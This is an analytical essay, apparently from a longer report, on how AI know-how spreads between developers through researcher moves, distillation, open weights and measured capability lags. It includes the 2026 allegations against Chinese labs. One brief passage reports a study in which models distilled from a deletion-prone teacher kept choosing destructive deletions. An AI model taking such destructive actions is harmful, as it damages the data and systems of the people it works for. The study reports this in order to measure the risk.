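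In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. People who had worked at American AI companies therefore cannot account for most of DeepSeek's skill. Its researchers could still learn from American papers and products without leaving China, and stricter visa or hiring rules would probably do little to stop that. Such rules might even send more skilled people to Chinese companies.

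### If AI systems do the research

Automation could reduce how much know-how leaks when researchers change employers. If an AI system writes the code, starts the runs and fixes the failing ones, much of the skill is in the system and not in the people who supervise it. The company keeps the system when a researcher leaves, and can cut off the researcher's access the same day. The researcher would still remember which ideas had worked. A new employer with an equally good system could use that knowledge quickly, while one without would gain much less.

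Each departure might also matter more. Suppose a company that used to employ 1,000 researchers needs only 100, each of whom oversees ten times as many experiments. If a tenth of the staff leave every year, ten people leave instead of a hundred, but they have overseen as many experiments as the hundred would have. They would take less know-how with them only to the extent that people cannot follow or remember everything their systems do.

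Companies are still competing hard for people. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring has grown by 23% a year since 2022. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), OpenAI rehired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, in the summer of 2026 to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. As long as people are still building such systems, those who know how may be the most valuable hires.

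If AI systems did research, the copying of files would be a more serious threat than it was in Ding's case, because a thief who took a system's weights would also get its research skill.

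## Distillation and open weights

Papers and departing researchers spread know-how. A competitor can also benefit from another developer's know-how without learning it. It can train its own model on the answers of the developer's model, which AI developers call distillation. If the developer has released the model's weights, the competitor can download the model.

### Matching a teacher's probabilities

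*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used the word "distillation" for a way to replace a large "teacher" model with a "student" that takes less compute to run. The models sorted inputs into categories. For a photograph of a BMW, a teacher might give a probability of 99% to "BMW", 0.99% to "garbage truck" and 0.01% to "carrot". An ordinary label would give only "BMW". The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and the student can learn from such comparisons how the teacher generalises.

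Very small probabilities hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. The teacher calculates a score z_i for each category i, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how evenly these scores spread the probability:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

Raising τ from 1 to 4 changes the BMW figures to 71%, 22% and 7%. Training then adjusts the student to minimise the loss

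L = −(1 − w)·τ²·Σ_i p_i·log(q_i) − w·log(s)

Here q_i is the student's probability for category i at the same temperature, s is its ordinary probability for the correct category, and w is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term moves the student towards the correct answer, which helps when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. The factor τ² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

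In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for other digits had given it information about which of them looked partly like a 3.

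### Learning from written answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal all these probabilities. Nathan Lambert (2026) points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the classic form of distillation.

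A competitor can still learn from the text. It collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each saved answer token by token, which means minimising

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for that token.

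Each saved token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation* that, with enough draws, training on text works towards the same goal as matching the probabilities directly. But training on text takes more data. If a token has a 10% chance, the full probabilities include that figure, while estimating it to within about one percentage point takes roughly 900 draws.

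Hiding a model's output probabilities may do little to protect it from competitors who train large students. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that training a student with 0.6 billion weights to match the teacher's probabilities raised its scores by 4.3 points in mathematics and 3.7 in programming. A student with 8 billion weights lost 1 point in mathematics and gained 0.6 in programming.

Hiding the model's reasoning is probably more useful. Suppose a school buys 15 boxes, each with 12 packs of 8 pens, and gives away a quarter of the pens. The answer, 1,080 pens left, gives a student model only the final number to imitate. A reasoning trace shows that there are 96 pens in a box, 1,440 in total and 360 to give away. Each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the student model can reuse the steps on other problems.

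Companies that hide a model's full reasoning often show a summary instead. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models trained on summaries from commercial frontier models still gained meaningful capability. They also tested defences that alter a model's written reasoning to make it less useful for training. On two sets of mathematics problems, students that gave more weight to the most helpful examples scored roughly 50% higher than students that treated all examples alike. Such a defence can therefore look stronger in a simple test than it would be against a determined competitor.

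A teacher model can also help a weaker one without supplying answers to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes how developers use a stronger model to remove errors from training data and to grade a weaker model's own attempts. Grading matters most for long tasks because they are harder to check. Judging whether a model has correctly translated a large program into another programming language, for example, takes a very capable grader.

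### What the student learns

Early experiments suggested that students mostly learned style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. When asked about a machine-learning technique, one student gave a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

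More imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger model did. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task also worked well. A student model trained on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

Later attempts at distillation worked better, probably because the copier now starts from a stronger model and can train it on reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI compared their scores on two sets of math problems, MATH and the harder AIME, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

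| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed on GPQA several-fold and on MATH by a factor of a hundred or more. Its tentative estimate across a broad set of tasks is a several-fold reduction, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

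Distillation also transfers habits, though unevenly. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights that was trained on 200 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out airline and retail tasks. The model copied nearly all the dependencies between Claude's actions, and its similarity score on this measure rose from 0.72 to 0.99. The order of its actions became only slightly more similar to Claude's.

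Distillation can transfer unwanted behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models distilled from a teacher that tended to delete things chose deletion 35.5% of the time, against a baseline of 1.2%. The figure ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, so a developer would find it hard to predict how much of a fault a student would inherit.

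Distillation does not transfer the method that produced the teacher. A reasoning trace shows how a model solved a problem, but it leaves out the training data mix, the reward design and the failed experiments. The student's developer would need this knowledge to build the next teacher. Distillation therefore improves the follower's model but adds little to the follower's knowledge stock K. If the leader cut off access, the follower would keep what its model had already learned, but further progress would depend on its own research and on other leaks.

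### Going beyond the teacher

The imitation loss is lowest when the student exactly matches the teacher's probabilities, so imitation alone does not train the student to outperform its teacher. A developer can get around this by training the student only on the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and the developer collects four attempts per problem and keeps a correct one if there is one. If the attempts are independent, the developer gets correct solutions to about 97% of the problems, so the student trains on better answers than the teacher usually produces. The share is lower in practice because a teacher tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, and the developer also needs a way to recognise correct answers.

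Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Reinforcement learning goes further than distillation. The student attempts problems itself, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and a follower short of chips can't collect them from a rival's model.

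A student model seems to learn best when it combines its own practice with help from a teacher model. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares three ways to train a student for long tasks. A student that learned only from its own successful attempts scored 52.1. One that imitated the teacher's responses scored 55.4, and one that consulted the teacher but learned from scores on its own attempts reached 59.8. In this experiment, consulting the teacher raised the score by 7.7 points over practice alone, more than twice the gain from imitation.

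### The 2026 allegations

Developers routinely distil their own models. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma models as examples. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard this as a breach of their terms of service, and Toner (2026) described it as a contractual violation in testimony to the US Senate.

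In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI told the House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek kept trying to distil frontier models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

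Anthropic's follow-up in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven Chinese developers and gave numbers for five of them. The numbers cover periods of different lengths, so the last column shows the daily average.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
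| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Anthropic says the other two developers used intermediaries. It accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

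Anthropic says Alibaba went beyond distillation and also used Claude to help build its training environments and research model designs. Unlike imitating Claude's answers, this could add directly to Alibaba's know-how.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, another American think tank, gives a smaller total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. That total covers only Anthropic's disclosures in February and June. The June disclosure attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. Those dates overlap with the period in the September report, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's numbers.

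The US government made the broadest accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese developers' use of American models. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said the distillation had been going on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

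Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but the two teachers came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list of Moonshot's teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

### China's reply

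China rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026), writing for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

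American companies do learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model, Inkling. But Moonshot had released that model openly, while Anthropic prohibits the equivalent use of Claude and does not sell access in China. The ministry's point that the technique is common therefore doesn't address the charge that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to obtain outputs they had no permission to use.

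### How much the exchanges were worth

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student learned. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February figures amounted to 150–400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. That is a lot for fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* puts OpenThoughts 3, a well-known collection of reasoning examples, at about 10 billion.

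Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but on the same assumptions they would contain up to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI says are enough to distil R1. The purpose of the exchanges matters more than their number. Anthropic says DeepSeek used some to grade answers and others to find acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, and neither use would have made its model much more capable.

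The September total would be 2–5 trillion tokens on Lambert's assumptions, far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning. The exchanges may have been shorter than he assumed, or much of the traffic may have served other purposes. Anthropic alleges, for instance, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

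Sources also disagree about the value of particular teacher models. The advisory says Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given their release dates. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, in which Z.ai tried to copy the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up.

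According to CNAS, outsiders can't run an experiment to measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. They would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. CNAS argues instead that firms in such a competitive market would not keep distilling if it didn't pay off. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth more than it costs. But access to a model can be cheap compared with a research programme, so a company might reasonably buy it for a modest gain.

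Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying. In *When Agents Look the Same*, the student model trained only on Claude's transcripts also came to respond more like DeepSeek's R1. Good training data can make models more alike even when neither has copied the other.

In SCSP's chart of model capability, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or at the very start of the period the three agencies describe. This timing doesn't support the claim that distillation was the core of Chinese progress, though earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation.

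*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on frontier models' outputs gives a student model a useful start in reasoning but is not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* expects that losing access to such outputs would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Both are informed judgements rather than measurements. Together with Epoch AI's estimate, they suggest distillation gives followers a real but limited saving, largest in specific skills.

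### Defences and legislation

Companies try to detect distillation from usage patterns and to make their models' outputs less useful for training. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, checks some users' identities and shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The three agencies also recommend that companies share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A company that alters answers will sometimes give worse ones to honest customers by mistake.

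Defences at one company can also push distillers towards other models. According to Anthropic, after Z.ai gave up on Fable, it turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Withholding a model from the general public seems to work better, though it means giving up customers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it restricts in this way.

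The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum against distillation in April 2026. According to the security association ASIS, the office warned that distilled models could appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as a new round of technology controls. Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers.

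### What open weights reveal

A company that releases a model's weights lets competitors see the model's architecture as well as its answers. The files show how many layers the network has and how those layers connect.

A model's size also indicates what it costs to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 95 billion of them for each token (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, so each token takes about 190 billion operations, a twenty-fifth of what using all the weights would take. But the computer still has to keep every weight in memory, and at one byte each, they would fill 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few people can therefore run such a model, although anyone may download it. A competitor that can run it can measure the cost directly, whereas with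 a closed model it sees only the price.

Weights reveal little about how the developer obtained them, and they normally come without the training data, the full training code or a record of failed experiments. Some developers publish more. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights, with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

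The weights also contain the result of the developer's compute, which a paper can't pass on. Suppose the company with 1,000 units of compute and a fourfold method releases a model that took all 4,000 units of its effective compute to train. A company with 100 units and the same method could train a model with only 400 units of effective compute, but it can download the one that took 4,000. It still can't train a model of that size, so until another release arrives, it can only improve the one it has.

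### What others build on a release

Other companies can host an open-weight model on their own chips, which helps a developer that has too few of its own. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3. Other developers can also fine-tune an open model for a particular purpose. By March 2026, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to figures Xinhua cites from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

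An open-weight model is also a better teacher for distillation than a closed one. Its user can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token, as in the original form of distillation, and the developer cannot hide the model's reasoning or close the user's account. The licence may still restrict what the user does with the outputs.

If a Chinese developer distils a closed American model into a student model and releases the student's weights, anyone can learn from the student without access to the original. CNAS warns that this spreads the gains among other Chinese developers. The case of Inkling suggests that they also reach American developers, although nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K2.5's ability came from American models.

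### Release policies in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 encouraged other Chinese developers to open their models. Epoch AI gives the example of Baidu, which abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-oss models in August 2025. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed and offer open versions only "eventually".

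Chinese developers have also withheld the weights of some models. Alibaba did not release the weights of its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, and in early 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving further towards closed releases. But in August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot released K3's weights in July but requires large commercial users to buy a licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

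The Chinese government has not settled on a policy either. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the speech leaves room for restrictions, since an open model can help attackers as well as legitimate users.

Developers who stop releasing weights can withhold only future models, because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. Stopping would hurt followers gradually, as the last open models fell further behind the frontier. Open models are still close to it, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

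## How fast know-how leaks

The four-month lag of open models shows how soon followers match a leader's results, but it does not directly give the catch-up rate σ, because followers also make their own discoveries. Estimating σ requires a reliable measure of the lag and a rough estimate of how much of the followers' progress is their own work, and both are hard to get.

### Lags on general tests

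Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. A closed model counted as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the resamples.

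This test is lenient. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. The gap also looks larger in points. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points, so open models seem to have fallen slightly further behind since.

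The newest figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so release-day figures make open models look closer than they usually are. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

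Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, but their average lag is longer than that of open models, partly because it includes the long wait for a match to GPT-4. The Chinese comparison also uses a stricter rule, which counts two models as equal only if they are within one ECI point of each other. Under that rule, open models trail by six months, close to the Chinese average.

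### Cyber capabilities, private tests and unreleased models

Lags tend to be longer in specific skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on hacking tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and a model can stall for lack of persistence as well as hacking skill.

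In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar result for the newer GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's own cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

A model's lag can vary from test to test. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In the network attack, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which had not been the best of its time. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broader set of benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the index that Raschka used, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading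 models.

The measured lag depends even more on whether a benchmark's questions are public than on their subject. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. This tuning makes the measured lag shorter than the lag in know-how. Private tests, however, can overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score.

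Leading companies also have models they have not released, so published lags are measured from too late a date. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before release, a four-month lag becomes seven months, minus any time the follower held back its own model. The right starting date depends on how the know-how leaks. A company distilling a leader's model has to wait until it can query the model, whereas a researcher who changes jobs can bring a method before any product uses it.

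### Shared progress and company secrets

Mertens and colleagues took a different approach and tried to separate the know-how that all developers gain from the know-how that particular developers keep. They fitted this equation to their 809 models:

log-odds of score = constant + b·log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The score is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of right answers to the share of wrong ones. The period effect is the gain common to all developers between three successive periods from late 2022 to March 2025. The developer effect is what one developer's models have in common. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

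The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. An effect of size e changes a score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(e/b). The effect for the last period is 0.69, which gives the shared efficiency gain of a factor of 7.5.

The 7.5-fold gain does not provide a dependable yearly rate of shared progress, because the study's results vary widely by period, model group and benchmark. The effect for the middle period is 0.70, so the whole gain had appeared by mid-2024 and nothing followed in the next nine months. Mertens and colleagues' estimates for the major developers' models alone imply a 2.2-fold gain, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. For the larger half of those models, the estimates imply a gain of about 50-fold. On a mathematics benchmark, the gain for all developers was elevenfold.

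Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. These contributions differ greatly between the best models and the most efficient ones. Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the first period, at 30%, and GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last, at 85%. Among models from major developers that reached 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 was the first and Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest.

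| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which would be more than enough to explain the whole improvement. By the same accounting, compute explained 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the basis for the summary figure of 80–90%. Minitron, by contrast, matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, with shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage contributing about equally. If small developers are included, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell almost 8,000-fold.

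The frontier result depends on applying the same b to models of every size. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, b is only 0.47. At that value, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would add 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and better methods would account for more of the improvement. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate, but compute remains the largest contributor when Mertens and colleagues leave out models with such estimates.

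Other limits bear more directly on leakage. The main results come from one benchmark, the data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which have since become the most capable models. Some of what looks like one company's secret may also have come from another company through a teacher model. The estimates are very uncertain for the companies with the most valuable secrets. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is estimated at about tenfold and Anthropic's at about ninefold, but the margins of error are so wide that neither may have had any advantage.

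Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume. The size of some developer effects supports this, but the study cannot measure the speed. A period effect includes methods that several companies found independently as well as methods that leaked. A developer effect is a constant, so the equation cannot show an advantage fading. Estimating σ would require developer effects that change over time, and the study had too few models per company to estimate those.

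### From a lag to a catch-up rate

A simple model shows what a lag implies about σ. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's know-how divided by the follower's. The leader's know-how grows at the rate nL. The follower's own research makes its know-how grow at the rate nF, and leakage closes the gap at the rate σ:

dG/dt = nL − nF − σ·G

The gap stops changing when G = (nL − nF)/σ. The leader needed G/nL years to cover that distance, so the follower's lag in years is

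lag = (1 − nF/nL)/σ

The gap in this catch-up form is proportional, so a follower with half the leader's know-how is equally far behind whether the leader has 20 units or 200. The earlier form measured the gap in units. If the follower only copies the leader, and the leader's know-how triples every year, a four-month lag corresponds to a σ of 3 in this form and 2.5 in the earlier one.

The table shows the σ that each lag implies. The last column shows how much the lag would grow if all leaks stopped for a year.

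| Follower's own progress, relative to the leader's | σ for a four-month lag | σ for a seven-month lag | Added lag after a year without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.7 | 12 months |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6 months |
| Nine-tenths | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 months |

A short lag alone does not prove that know-how leaks fast. Two cases can have the same four-month lag even if know-how leaks ten times as fast in one as in the other. The lag can also occur without any leakage, because a follower that started four months after the leader and progressed equally fast would stay four months behind without learning anything from the leader.

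In late October 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied on Epoch AI's general index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about seven weeks old (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A seven-week lag would mean a σ of 7 if Google did nothing but copy. But Google also does a great deal of its own research, so we can infer very little about leakage from its short lag.

The measured lags are also an imperfect measure of σ, because they compare capabilities and σ concerns know-how. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch AI index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, from August 2025. Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Even if methods improve tenfold a year, six months of progress would reduce the compute needed only about threefold. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Moonshot's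 methods were better than OpenAI's.

That is possible, but there are other explanations. OpenAI may have used compute wastefully, and Moonshot may have gained from distillation or from tuning for public tests. Distillation and tuning raise a follower's scores without adding much to its know-how, so they make its capability lag shorter than its know-how lag. A shortage of compute makes the capability lag longer than the know-how lag.

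### Separating copying from independent research

Spending gives some indication of how far behind a follower would be without access to anyone else's work. If such a follower repeated the leader's spending two years later, it would reach the same capability about two years later. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai was spending about $370 million a year on research compute, a little less than the $433 million Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023. Z.ai was almost two years behind in spending and perhaps a year and a half behind in compute, since chips had become cheaper.

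GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch AI index, just below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That suggests Z.ai was only about eight months behind a company that spent even more than Anthropic. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic's figure also covers the cost of serving customers. But Z.ai seems to have got much more for its money than a company working in isolation would have.

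The catch-up form in units can turn this reasoning into an estimate of σ. Let n be the growth rate of both companies' research effort, f the follower's effort as a share of the leader's, and r its know-how as a share of the leader's. If neither company forgets anything, the shares are steady when

σ = n·(r − f)/(1 − r)

Suppose effort triples every year, so n is 1.1, and the follower's effort is a tenth of the leader's. Without leaks, the follower would be 2.1 years behind. A four-month lag requires r to be 0.69 and σ to be about 2, while a seven-month lag requires r to be 0.53 and σ to be about 1.

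These values are tentative because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that a dollar of research produces as much know-how at both companies, but a Chinese company may pay lower salaries or concentrate on fewer projects. The second is that the capability lag equals the know-how lag. If distillation accounts for part of the followers' scores, their know-how is further behind and σ is lower. Still, a follower with so much less compute is unlikely to make nine-tenths of the leader's progress by itself, so a σ as low as 0.3 looks improbable for such companies.

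An interruption in leakage would be more informative. If a leader stopped publishing and cut off access to its models, a follower that had relied on copying would fall further behind by almost a month every month, while one that did nine-tenths as much research as the leader would hardly fall further behind. In practice, leaders close one channel at a time and followers switch to another, so the change in the lag would show only the closed channel's contribution.

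Sudden leads offer another test of how fast know-how leaks. If the companies' own rates of progress stay the same, leakage halves an extra lead in ln 2/σ years, which is about three months at a σ of 3 and more than two years at a σ of 0.3. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. If they do, the time they take will be evidence about σ, but only alongside data on research spending, because a follower alarmed by the jump may work harder, which would close the gap faster without any additional leakage.

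Growth rates are of limited use for this purpose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluator METR to fit trends to the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. The open models' rate includes whatever they gained from leaks, so it cannot be used as nF.

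Mozilla's figures do show why it matters whether the lag is steady. When the gap is changing, the equation for G gives

σ = (nL − nF − dG/dt)/G

If the two doubling times held, the gap in task length, now a factor of 1.74, would close in about eleven months. For a follower that makes nine-tenths of the leader's progress itself, these figures imply a σ of 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 if the lag were steady. But lags on different tests have moved in different directions. AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general capability rose from three months to four.

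### RAND's slower estimate

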